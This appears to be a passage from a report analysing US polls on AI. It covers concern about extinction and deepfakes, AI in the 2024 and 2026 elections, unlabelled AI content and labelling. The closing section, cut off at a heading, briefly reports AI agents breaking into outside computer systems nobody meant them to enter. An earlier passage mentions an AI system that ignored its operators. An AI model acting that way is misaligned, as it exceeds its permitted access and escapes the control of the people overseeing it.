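YouGov's recent AI surveys also ask about "the spread of misleading video and audio deep fakes". YouGov (2025) reports that 58% were very concerned about them in March 2025 and 63% in June. This 5-point rise is within the 5.7-point margin of error for the change. The true margin may be wider, because YouGov's 2026 survey showed each respondent only 10 of 15 possible harms, chosen at random. If YouGov did the same in 2025, about two thirds of each sample rated deepfakes, and the margin is nearly 7 points.

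Measured concern about extinction rose by 6 points and concern about deepfakes by 5. Only the first increase passed the threshold for a clear rise, but the two are so close that the data are consistent with both worries having risen equally.

The two figures also differ in which answers they include. YouGov's headline figure for extinction combines "very" and "somewhat" concerned, while its figure for deepfakes includes only "very" concerned. A shift from "not very" to "somewhat" concerned therefore raises only the extinction figure, and a shift from "somewhat" to "very" raises only the deepfakes figure.

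The mismatch also makes the gap between the two worries look too small. Setting June's 43% for extinction beside 63% for deepfakes suggests a gap of 20 points, but only 16% were very concerned about extinction, so the gap in strong concern was 47 points. The spring 2026 survey allows both comparisons:

| Possible result of AI, spring 2026 | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
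| Misleading deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 80% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 45% |

Concern about oversight was almost as common as concern about deepfakes, as it was in Verasight's surveys the previous summer. The oversight item is just as ambiguous here as in those surveys.

Concern about deepfakes also has less room to rise than concern about extinction. Only 7% of respondents were not very or not at all concerned about deepfakes, compared with 38% for extinction. Another 12% weren't sure about deepfakes, so total concern can grow by at most about 19 percentage points. This is a good reason to track strong concern about deepfakes, which was 63% in both June 2025 and spring 2026.

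### Do the fall and the rise match the news?

The series seems to follow the news in broad outline, but much less convincingly in detail. Concern was high just after the pause letter, fell as the letter faded from memory, and rose again as AI systems improved.

The series has no reading from before the letter, so it can't show whether the letter raised concern. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked more broadly for years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. This rise came around the time of the letter, but ChatGPT had also just reached millions of people, and Pew's figures can't separate the effects of the two.

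Warnings about extinction became more prominent after April 2023. That May, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and in early November governments held a summit in England on the dangers of advanced AI. Even so, concern on November 20 was the same as in April or slightly lower, which suggests that the warnings had no lasting effect.

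The drop in late 2024 came just after a presidential election, when people may have been thinking about other things. It also coincided with a change of format. The April 3 poll had only three questions, and YouGov published the November 2023 result as a single question. The low results came from surveys with many questions about AI, including ordinary ones about work and society. People who have just considered AI's effect on their own jobs may find extinction more far-fetched. Format can't explain the recovery, though, because later results came from the same kind of survey as the low ones.

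Changes in YouGov's weighting probably had very little effect. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Republicans in the weighted samples rose from 28% to 33%, and the share of Democrats fell from 33% to 31%. If each group's concern is held at its spring 2026 level, these changes would shift the total by about 0.2 points.

The recovery in 2025 looks like part of a wider change of mood. Between March and June, strong concern about dependence on technology, loss of human creativity and less face-to-face contact also rose by 5 points each. The share with little or no trust in AI to give accurate information rose from 43% to 50%. These questions have little to do with machines escaping control. However, the increases are not independent evidence, because the same people answered all the questions, and a sample that happened to include more worriers would raise every figure.

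A longer run of surveys suggests the change of mood was real. The share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June, an increase far too large to be due to chance. But people hadn't become more pessimistic about everything. Among workers, 35% were concerned about losing their job or hours to AI, about the same as in the previous two years, and the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry had fallen from 48% in August 2024 to 31%.

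Pew's question doesn't show the same rise. The share of respondents who were more concerned than excited was 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Pew took no reading between August 2024 and June 2025, so it would have missed a short dip that winter. Its question also asks people to weigh concern against excitement, and they can become more concerned about a particular danger without changing their overall answer. Still, Pew uses a probability panel, and its steady results are a reason to be cautious about interpreting the fluctuations in YouGov's.

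General disapproval of AI therefore explains the 2025 rise at least as well as news about extinction does. It doesn't fit the data perfectly either, since between December 2024 and March 2025 pessimism about AI's effect on society rose by 6 points while concern about extinction rose by only 1.

### Age and politics

In the redesigned April 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. By spring 2026, the two groups were about equally concerned, at 43% and 44%. Samples of a few hundred have wide margins of error, and opt-in panels are especially unreliable for young adults. But the 17-point fall among the young and the 14-point rise among the old both exceed the margin of error for a change, which would be about 12 points if the 2023 poll had around 200 people in each group.

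In 2023, the youngest adults were also more likely than the oldest to expect some kind of extinction within a decade (30% compared with 13%), so their concern about AI was partly general pessimism. Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to explain the pattern, although 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often in 2023 were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Overall concern didn't rise as AI use spread, so the first regular users were probably already more worried, perhaps because they were younger or followed AI more closely.

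Liberals and conservatives now differ more on this question. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (September 2026) reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. Even if each poll had only 300 liberals, the margin of error on the change among liberals would be about 10 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain their 19-point rise. The one-point drop among conservatives is small enough to be sampling error.

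The results for liberals and conservatives also allow a rough estimate of concern among all Americans that September, assuming that 30% of adults are liberal, 35% are conservative, and 35% are moderates or have no clear ideology. If this last group was as concerned as political independents had been in the spring (38%), the overall figure would be 47%. If their concern was midway between that of liberals and conservatives, it would be 52%. Both estimates are above the spring figure of 45%, but the difference could be due to chance.

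It is unclear when liberals and conservatives moved apart. In spring 2026, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned, a gap well within the margin of error. A month earlier, YouGov had found a wider gap, 46% to 37%, when it asked about "a technology" ending the human race. Some Democrats are moderates, so the most liberal could already have moved apart from the rest without this showing clearly in the party figures. By September 18–21, the parties were far apart on a broader question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats thought the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

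Asking people to choose among causes can hide or even reverse this split. When YouGov let people pick up to three likely causes of extinction in August 2025, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans included AI. Democrats had a strong alternative in climate change, which 56% of them picked, compared with 12% of Republicans. Rethink Priorities found the same pattern in 2023, when 3% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans chose AI as the single most likely cause.

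News probably contributed to the rise among liberals. The AI incidents of that summer came after the spring survey, and Lost Coast Outpost's *POLL! Are You Worried That A.I. Might Kill Us All?* (2026) reports that on September 8 a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic warned publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. But conservatives could hear the same warnings, and they were no more concerned than in 2023. Either the two groups follow different news or they react differently to the same stories. Liberals may also have come to distrust AI for other reasons, which could make them readier to believe that it threatens extinction. In YouGov's survey of early 2026, Democrats were much more concerned than Republicans about technology's effect on the environment (75% to 39%) and on economic inequality (70% to 44%).

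## Deepfakes and the elections of 2024

Elections are a useful test of how worry responds to events, because pollsters can ask people beforehand what they expect. Before the American presidential election of November 2024, most adults expected AI to spread falsehoods about it. Researchers and fact-checkers later found much less AI-made deception than many had feared. But worry had not clearly fallen when pollsters repeated their pre-election questions in 2026. By then, midterm campaigns were running AI-made ads on a much larger scale than campaigns had in 2024.

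A similar prediction about the 2020 US election had proved wrong. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) cites a poll in which 42% of people thought it very or extremely likely that deepfakes would be used to mislead voters that year. A year before the election, the security company Nisos took the minority view that disinformation campaigns would not use deepfakes widely, and it was right. There were better reasons to expect trouble in 2024, because by then cheap AI tools let almost anyone make fake images and voices.

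### What Americans expected

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked 1,017 adults on October 19–23, 2023, whether AI would increase or decrease the spread of false or misleading information in the 2024 election. Swenson and O'Brien reported for the Associated Press that 58% expected an increase, 6% expected a decrease and about a third expected little difference.

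Few of these people could have been speaking from experience. AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023) reports that 54% had read or heard little or nothing about AI. The Hill's *Majority of Americans think AI will increase 2024 election misinformation* reports that 61% of those who had heard more expected AI to increase election misinformation. The share among those who had heard little or nothing must therefore have been about 55%, so having heard more about AI made little difference.

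Pollsters later asked more directly about concern. In May 2024, The Independent's *Wide majority of Americans worry AI will be used* (2024) reported that 78% of respondents to a survey by Elon University in North Carolina were at least somewhat concerned that AI would be used to manipulate voters' views of the candidates. Pew Research Center (2024) put a similar question to 4,878 adults between August 26 and September 2, and a majority were highly concerned that people trying to influence the election would use AI to create and distribute fake or misleading information. Asked how AI would mostly be used in the campaign, 39% said for bad purposes and 5% for good ones, while 27% expected an even mix and 28% weren't sure.

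These results don't show worry growing as the vote approached. AP-NORC asked what people expected, not how worried they were. Its question also offered "no difference" as an answer, which probably attracted people who would have chosen "somewhat concerned" in the Elon poll.

### The robocall and what followed

The best-known deepfake of the campaign was an automated phone call to New Hampshire voters in January 2024, in which a voice like President Biden's discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Within days, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in such calls, as Tuquero (2024) recounts in *‘Not the AI election’*. Sixteen states also passed laws on AI.

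Any effect of the robocall on public opinion is hard to find. In AP-NORC polls, the share of respondents with little or no confidence in information from AI was 61% in October 2023 and 64% in the summer of 2024, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the question was about chatbots' answers, and a person could be alarmed by a faked phone call without trusting ChatGPT any less.

Pew has asked over several years how confident people are that technology companies will prevent the misuse of their platforms to influence elections. The share who were at least somewhat confident fell from 33% in 2018 to 27% in the summer of 2020 and 20% in the 2024 survey. Much of this decline came before convincing AI fakes were easy to make, so deepfakes can't be the whole cause.

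Fact-checkers who followed the campaign concluded that AI had played a minor part. Tuquero, who covers misinformation for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, later said that AI was not the main source of misinformation in 2024, according to CNS Maryland's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026). Prominent people could already spread falsehoods widely without AI. Poynter (2024) gives the example of Donald Trump's repeated false claim that illegal immigrants were being brought into the country to vote. In October 2024, more than half of Americans said they were concerned about noncitizens voting. Poynter also describes a study in which AI-generated images spread less than traditional memes.

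Very little money went into AI-generated ads either. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political ads, found less than $50,000 of spending on them in the 2024 campaigns, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Evidence from other countries is similar, though there is less of it. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, reports that in 2024 people used AI to fake events and candidates' encounters less than researchers had expected. Campaigns and propagandists used it more broadly, including to make obviously artificial promotional images and to drown out rival messages. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) found little evidence that AI fakes had materially affected any election result, though it was published before the American vote.

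Findings like these measure how much deception people noticed, not how many votes it changed. Fact-checkers examine claims that have attracted attention, and ad trackers can miss a fake that looks real. Both would probably miss a convincing fake in a private message group. The main argument that deepfakes didn't decide the election is therefore that they seem to have been rare. If few people saw them, they couldn't have changed enough votes to decide the election, except perhaps in a very close race.

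### Did people stop worrying?

The concern questions from the Elon and Pew polls would be the best ones to repeat, but the repeated questions available come from other surveys and cover AI or misinformation more broadly. AP-NORC asked several questions in both 2024 and 2026, surveying about 1,000 adults from a probability panel each time in late July and early August. Its *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) compares the results. Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026) repeats a forced-choice question from January 2020.

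| Repeated question | Before the 2024 vote | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI's effect on how they get information | 52% (2024) | 47% |
| Little or no confidence in information from AI | 64% (2024) | 49% |
| Extremely or very concerned that foreign governments will influence the news Americans see | 40% (2024) | 41% |
| Easy to know whether election information is true | 38% (2024) | 30% |
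| Easy to know whether information in general is true | 36% (2024) | 37% |
| Misleading information is the biggest threat to elections | 35% (January 2020) | 26% |

The first question comes closest to measuring worry about AI and misinformation. AP-NORC's 2026 survey had a margin of error of 4.1 points. If the 2024 survey had about the same margin, the margin of error on the change is 5.8 points, so the 5-point fall could be due to chance. Worry may have eased a little or not at all, but a large rise is very unlikely.

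However, that question covers more than deepfakes. People also get information from chatbots and AI search summaries, and distrust of those fell by 15 points. Growing confidence in chatbots could have lowered overall concern while worry about deepfakes rose. YouGov's question on deepfakes can't show whether this happened, because its earliest result here is from March 2025, after the election.

The share of people who find it easy to judge election information fell by more than chance would usually produce, but deepfakes may not be the reason. The share who found it easy to learn how to register to vote also fell by 8 points, from 71% to 63%, and AI fakes have little to do with that. The 2024 survey was about a presidential election and the 2026 survey was about a midterm, which usually gets less coverage. People's answers about information in general barely changed.

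Marist's question makes people choose one threat, so the share choosing misleading information may have fallen only because people became more worried about other threats. The share choosing voter fraud rose from 24% to 33%, and the share choosing voter suppression rose from 16% to 24%. In 2026, Republicans mostly chose fraud, Democrats most often chose suppression, and misleading information was the top choice only among independents. The polls were also six years apart, so they can't show what part the 2024 elections played.

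The timing of AP-NORC's surveys also limits what they can show. The first came three months before the 2024 election and the second almost two years later. The figures would look the same if worry had fallen in the winter after the election and recovered when new deepfakes appeared.

If worry did stay level, several things could explain it. Many people may never have heard that the predicted flood of deepfakes failed to arrive, because news outlets report on deepfakes but not on their absence. Others may have thought it did arrive. In September 2024, Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Views of 2024 Election News* (2024) found that most adults saw inaccurate election news at least somewhat often and that about half found it difficult to tell what was true. Few of them could have known how much of the inaccurate news came from AI. Since AI tools kept improving, even people who knew that 2024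 had gone better than expected had reason to worry about the next election.

### The 2026 midterms

AI-made political advertising became common in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project had identified 33 ads by May, with spending of about $20 million. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported 164 ads and just under $80 million in early September. By October 11, the totals were 220 ads and more than $137 million. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a final total more than 3,000 times that of 2024. The researchers found these ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own monitoring, and they consider their counts too low because ads often don't disclose AI use. Closer monitoring may account for part of the growth since 2024, but surely not most of it.

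Not all of the ads in this count were deceptive. Some used AI in place of stock footage, for example to show a handshake. Others, including some of the most prominent, made a candidate appear to say things they had not said. One group, Citizens for Sanity, posted six AI-made ads mocking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. PolitiFact describes one in which a lifelike Talarico appears to say that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist". Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, later released an ad with another artificial Talarico. Walker (2026) explains in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that this ad combined real remarks, changed some of the wording and left out some of the context. A viewer who believed it would have been misled, but less than by a wholly invented speech.

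Polls found that people disliked such ads and expected them to mislead. In Marist's survey of 1,591 adults in early March, 85% of respondents, including more than eight in ten supporters of each party, thought it likely or very likely that AI-made political content would spread misleading information about the midterms. But only 26% named misleading information as the biggest threat to elections. The 85% can't be compared with AP-NORC's 58% from 2023, because AP-NORC asked whether AI would *increase* the spread of falsehoods. Someone who expected AI only to replace older kinds of falsehood could have answered "likely" to Marist and "no difference" to AP-NORC.

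By October, many voters thought AI ads had fooled them. *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) reports on a poll by Scripps News and Talker Research. An earlier version of the article gave the figure as 40%. Either number is a poor measure of how many people the ads deceived, because people who never found out they were fooled can't report it, and others may have mistaken a real ad for a fake and wrongly reported being fooled.

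In another October poll, 1,568 likely voters judged what campaigns should be allowed to do. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* that 95% considered it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they had never said, and that telling viewers about the AI barely changed this. Most (84%) also objected to a campaign imitating its own candidate's voice, though the candidate would presumably have agreed to it. The foundation that commissioned the poll is linked to political consultants, who use these tools, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the opposition.

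AP-NORC's 2026 survey can't show how the public reacted to this wave of ads, because it ended on August 10, before Paxton's ad and much of the spending. The October polls didn't repeat earlier questions. The figures show that worry had not clearly fallen by the summer of 2026, but they don't show whether it rose in the last weeks of the campaign.

### Is the worry itself harmful?

Some people see public worry about election deepfakes as a sensible response to a technology that is improving quickly. Others think the worry itself does damage, because people who expect to be deceived stop believing true information.

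The evidence for the first view is mostly about what AI fakes can do. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an experiment in which people judged falsehoods written by GPT-3, an early language model, to be accurate more often than falsehoods written by humans. It also cites a study of 27,000 people in 27 countries, who found AI-generated fake news more believable and were more willing to share it. The Express Tribune (2026) describes a 2025 study which found that people struggle to identify deepfake videos and that the videos affect their opinions. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher quoted by Walker, argues that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave negative feelings even in viewers who know the scene is artificial.

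These findings make the worry reasonable, but they don't show that deepfakes change elections. GPT-3 was already available in 2020, and neither that election nor the next one brought the predicted flood of AI-generated misinformation. The ability to write believable lies adds little if such lies are already plentiful and the hard part is getting people to notice them. But the worry may be part of the reason the flood didn't come in 2024. The robocall ban and the state laws might have deterred some campaigns from using deepfakes, in which case the warnings look exaggerated partly because people acted on them. It would be very hard to find out how many deepfakes these measures prevented.

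The second view starts from the idea that once everybody knows recordings can be faked, a guilty politician can dismiss a genuine one. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend." Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Walker that this worries him more than people being duped. Travis Ridout, who helps run the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to believe nothing at all. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, describe survey data in which one of election officials' main concerns was that AI-generated content might undermine public trust in elections.

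These are informed opinions about a plausible danger, but the polls offer only weak support for them. If years of warnings had made people doubt everything, more of them should find it difficult to know whether information is true. In AP-NORC's surveys, 30% found it difficult in 2020 and 28% in both 2024 and 2026. The share who trusted federal information about elections and politics a great deal or quite a bit fell from 22% to 13% between 2024 and 2026, but a new president took office in between. Trust in federal agencies as a source rose among Republicans and fell sharply among Democrats, which looks like a reaction to the new administration rather than to deepfakes.

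Many people still trust photographs and video. In the 2026 survey, 29% were very or extremely likely to consider information factual if they had seen a photograph or video of it, compared with 17% if the media had verified it. Another 44% were moderately likely to consider information factual if they had seen a photograph or video. AP-NORC doesn't report an earlier figure, so trust in pictures may have been higher before. Even a clear fall would be hard to interpret, because people could lose trust after seeing fakes or after hearing warnings about them. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to warn a randomly chosen group, then compare how much warned and unwarned people believe genuine recordings.

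Whether wariness helps or harms people also depends on how common fakes are. Suppose someone watches 1,000 political clips, of which 10 are fake. If she believes them all, she makes 10 mistakes. If warnings lead her to reject 80% of the fakes but also 5% of the real clips, she makes about 52 mistakes, nearly all of them by rejecting real clips. If 200 of the clips were fake, she would make 200 mistakes by believing everything and 80 by being wary. At these invented rates, wariness reduces mistakes overall when more than about 6% of the clips are fake.

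Nobody knows what share of the content voters see is fake, and it must differ greatly between a television news broadcast and an anonymous social media account. The share was probably very low for most voters in 2024, when general suspicion may well have done them more harm than good. By the autumn of 2026, a Texan watching ads about the Senate race had much better reason to be suspicious.

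## Being deceived by AI content that is not labelled

Undisclosed AI content can upset people even when nothing in it is false. A man who receives a kind and accurate letter of condolence from a friend might be upset to learn that the friend had a chatbot write it, because he thought the words were his friend's own. An election deepfake, by contrast, misleads voters about what somebody said or did.

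Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) reports the results of a June 2025 survey of 5,023 American adults. In several questions, respondents imagined that they had liked something, learned from it or found it helpful, and later found out that AI was behind it. About half of the sample answered each of these questions.

| What AI turned out to be behind | View gets worse | No change | View improves |
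|---|---|---|---|
| A local candidate's speech | 71% | 25% | 3% |
| An article on a familiar news site | 56% | 36% | 7% |
| A painting | 49% | 48% | 3% |
| A doctor's choice of treatment | 45% | 41% | 13% |
| A helpful customer service chat | 41% | 53% | 6% |
| A song | 38% | 58% | 3% |

None of these scenarios mentions false content, so many people must object to AI for other reasons. They seem to mind most when they expect to learn something from who the author is, as with a campaign speech, which ought to show what the candidate thinks. They seem to mind less about a song, which can be good whoever wrote it. The news article is a mixed case because respondents rated how confident they would be in what they had learned, and anyone who believes that chatbots make things up has a reason to be less confident.

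Some of the objection to unlabelled AI content may be dislike of AI's work rather than resentment at not being told. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in online book reviews, describes an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when researchers presented them as AI-generated. Participants believed they knew the source before they rated the paintings, so concealment can't explain the lower scores.

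Disclosure matters to people even when AI is used for routine tasks. Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans say they should be told* reports that, in June 2026, most adults thought healthcare providers should tell them about AI use even for administrative tasks. People have little reason to admire or doubt an appointment schedule, but some respondents may have been worried about the privacy of their medical records.

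### Who thinks they can tell

In its June 2025 survey, Pew asked respondents how important it was to them to be able to tell whether pictures, video and text were made by AI or people. It was extremely important to 46% and very important to 30%, while 6% said it was not too or not at all important. Pew also asked how confident they were that they could tell. Only 3% were extremely confident and 9% very confident, while 35% were somewhat confident and 53% not too or not at all confident. The two questions appeared on the same screen in random order, and the survey's margin of error was 1.6 points.

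*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) connects the first result with a wish for personal control, since 61% of respondents wanted more say over how AI is used in their own lives. But someone can think it very important to recognize AI content without worrying about it. Pew also hadn't asked about labels, although Search Engine Journal's *Pew: Most Americans Want AI Labels, Few Trust Detection* presented the 76% as support for them.

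In a part of the survey that measured worry more directly, Pew asked 1,515 people who rated AI's risks to society as high or very high to give their main reason in their own words. Difficulty in telling what is real came up in 11% of answers, AI taking over in 9%, and a lack of control over AI in 8%. In Pew's broader groupings, 18% gave reasons related to the accuracy of information and 17% gave reasons related to human control. As in the narrowest Civiqs categories, the two groups of worries were almost equally common when people answered without being prompted by a list.

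Pew hasn't published a repeat of its two questions about telling AI content from content made by people. Neither question appears in the February results in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). Pew Research Center's *AI images blur reality of Iran war* (2026) still used the 2025 confidence figure in March 2026, when fake images of the war were circulating.

Two Verasight polls from 2025 seem to contradict Pew. *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* covers a survey from that summer, and *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos* covers one from November.

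| Survey | Type of content | Confident, top answers only | At least "somewhat" confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | Pictures, video and text | 12% (extremely or very) | 47% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Text, images or video | 16% (very) | 57% |
| Verasight, November 2025 | Videos | 45% (completely or fairly) | 71% |

Much of the contradiction comes from the answer scales. Pew's headline figure leaves out people who are "somewhat confident", who make up most of the majority in Verasight's summer survey. In the November survey, three of the five answers count as confidence, and "fairly confident" is an easier claim to make than "very confident". Videos may also seem easier to judge than text. *Can You Identify AI Content?* (O'Rourke, 2026) reports a CNET survey in which 44% of American adults who use social media were confident they could tell real from AI content. These polls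 differ too much to show whether confidence is rising or falling.

### Are people as bad at it as they fear?

People who doubt they can recognise AI content are probably right, at least about text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) cites two studies, from 2021 and 2023, as evidence that AI-generated text has become largely indistinguishable from human writing. AI models have improved a great deal since then. The video evidence in the previous section also suggested that people struggle to identify deepfakes.

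If so, most of the confident people are overconfident. But a skilled minority may not show up in an average, and only a study that compares the same people's confidence with their scores could show whether the confident ones do better. The answer may also differ between chatbot essays and images with obvious errors, such as extra fingers.

People get poor feedback in everyday life on how well they spot AI content. Suppose someone sees 20 AI images in a week, and eight have obvious flaws. He spots those eight, takes the other twelve for photographs and never learns otherwise. He thinks he has caught every fake, though he has missed more than half. He would need somebody to correct him. Rafferty reported that 43% of voters thought AI ads had fooled them in 2026, and presumably some of them had been corrected in this way.

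The ways people check content make this problem worse. In the CNET survey, 60% of social media users looked for visual clues such as distorted hands or odd shadows, which only expose bad fakes. Only 25% searched for the image or video elsewhere, although finding the original source can work even when the fake is perfect, and 5% used detection software.

### Expectations for online news

People who can't tell what AI has made may also expect online information to become less reliable. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of June and July 2026, 51% of American adults expected AI to harm the accuracy of online news and information over ten years, while 12% expected a positive effect. Another 27% thought the good and bad effects would be equal, and 9% weren't sure. Annenberg has asked this only once, so there is no trend.

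In the same survey, more people expected AI to harm privacy and data security (69%), children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%) than expected it to harm news. Expectations for news differed more by age than by experience with AI. Among adults under 30, 63% expected harm to the accuracy of news, compared with 43% of those aged 65 and over. The gap between people who hadn't used AI in the past month (57%) and heavy users (49%) was small enough to be due to chance.

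This question is about misinformation, since unlabeled AI articles would not harm accuracy if they were all correct. In a survey that summer, AP-NORC asked more directly about telling true from false, and the answers were less pessimistic. Of those surveyed, 34% thought AI would make it harder to know which information about the government is true, 22% thought AI would make this easier, and 43% expected no difference. People can apparently expect the internet to get worse without expecting to be fooled themselves, though AP-NORC's narrower subject may also explain some of the difference.

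### Support for labels

Most Americans support requiring labels on AI content. Verasight's *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support* reports that in the summer of 2025, 71% of American adults favored clear labels on content that AI had generated or heavily modified. Only 6% opposed them, and the rest were neutral or unsure. The Program for Public Consultation (2026) found even more support, 86%, for labels on deepfakes distributed to the public, including 89% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats. But its question offered no neutral option. The introduction to the question also explained that deepfakes can look completely real, so the question was partly about preventing false beliefs.

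Verasight's May 2026 poll, *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life*, does more to distinguish wanting to know when AI was used from wanting to prevent false content. It found that 74% thought political campaigns should always have to disclose using AI to write, edit or generate messages. Another 10% would require disclosure only for images, video or audio, and 8% only when the content was misleading. If people cared only about false content, far more of them would probably have chosen the last option.

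Labels wouldn't satisfy every objection to AI content. A label lets viewers know that a video is fake, but it doesn't help the person whose face is in it. In Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025), 84% of respondents agreed that people need protection from AI copies of their voice or appearance made without their permission.

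Support might also weaken if pollsters mentioned drawbacks, which Verasight did not. In a January 2026 survey for FIRE (2026), a group that campaigns for free speech, 72% of respondents were concerned that officials could use laws restricting AI content to suppress criticism of them. A labeling rule is a mild restriction, though, and many people probably want labels but distrust whoever would enforce them.

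### What labels do to belief

Experiments suggest that AI labels make people trust content less, whether or not it deserves their trust. In mid-2024, Wang and colleagues showed 3,861 British adults from a probability panel an article about universal basic income, styled as a BBC News page. For a randomly chosen half, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence attributing the report to ChatGPT. These readers rated its accuracy 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale than those who saw the same text without the label.

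That is a small effect. The label made readers less interested in the policy, but it had no statistically significant effect on their support for it or on their general concern about online misinformation. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 1,601 Americans who read AI-written messages about public policies. A label may satisfy someone who wants to know where a message came from, while doing little to stop the message from changing their mind.

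Labels can also mislead people about content that doesn't carry one. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment with true and false claims, some illustrated with AI images and some with human-made images. Labelling the AI images made participants less likely to believe the claims that came with them, whether those claims were true or false. It also made participants more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Participants treated the label as a judgment of the claim, although it only described how the image was made.

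One remedy is to label posts that may mislead people, rather than posts made with AI. According to *Unspectacular Feed*, researchers have tested both kinds of label, and both reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels that only mentioned AI barely changed whether people intended to engage with a post, and warnings about harm were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation. But these warnings require someone to decide which posts are misleading, which is much harder than recording which tool made them. They also don't help people who want to know whether a person wrote what they are reading.

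*Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, even among people who already suspected it. Writers who expect to lose trust this way, and who know that readers can't recognize AI text, have a good reason not to disclose their use of AI. This is an argument for compulsory labels, but it also suggests that the people with the most to hide would be the most likely to break the rule.

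### Would a news story change this worry?

Worry about undisclosed AI content might respond less to single news events than fear of losing control does, but nobody has shown this. Pew's two questions have not been repeated, so the closest long-running measures are about deepfakes and misinformation, and their results are ambiguous. In YouGov's surveys, concern about deepfakes and about extinction rose by similar amounts between March and June 2025.

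Daily exposure is one reason to expect a difference. Most people know about rogue AI only from news and films, while many see AI content every day. Verasight's *Eight-in-ten Americans see AI on social media at least sometimes* reports that in May 2026, 36% of Americans saw it on social media often and 20% always. Suppose a person's impression is the average of all the cases they have come across. After *n* cases, a new one moves the average by 1/(*n* + 1) of the distance between them. Someone who has heard three stories about AI escaping control would shift a quarter of the way towards the fourth, while someone who has seen 99 pieces of AI content would shift only a hundredth of the way towards the next.

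Some indirect evidence supports the idea that experience matters. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans say they often come across inaccurate news* reports that people who often see news they think is inaccurate are more likely to find it hard to know what is true. But the August 2025 survey can't show which comes first, because people who already distrust the news may be quicker to call it inaccurate. The question also wasn't about AI.

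Other evidence counts against exposure as the main explanation. The share of Americans who interact with AI several times a day or more rose from 27% in August 2024 to 36% in February 2026, according to Pew, but AP-NORC found no rise in concern about AI's effect on how people get information. So more exposure doesn't simply mean more worry, though it could still make worry steadier without raising it. The British experiment is harder to reconcile even with that weaker claim. About half of the participants Wang and colleagues asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so their opinions should have been easy to change, yet the label didn't measurably change their concern about misinformation. However, the label was only a line at the end of an article, which is a much weaker prompt than a week of headlines.

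Two other explanations seem at least as good. First, concern about deception is already so high that it has little room to rise, as YouGov's figures for deepfakes showed. Second, people seem to want to be told about AI more as a matter of principle than because they expect harm. A new scandal therefore gives someone who thinks a campaign should always admit to using AI little reason to change their answer. News of an AI system that ignored its operators, by contrast, can make loss of control seem more likely, which gives people a reason to worry more.

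Pollsters could test the exposure explanation by questioning the same people before and after a widely reported fake. If the explanation is right, people who rarely see AI content should change their answers more than people who see it every day.

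## The AI agent incidents and warnings of July to October 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into outside computer systems that nobody had meant them to enter. In September, the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. Polls from the following weeks found most Americans concerned that AI could act on its own to harm people or threaten human survival. Most of the questions were new, so they can't show whether worry had risen. Answers to the few that pollsters had asked before changed little. When people had to choose, more worried about humans misusing AI than about agents acting alone.

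### What the public could see

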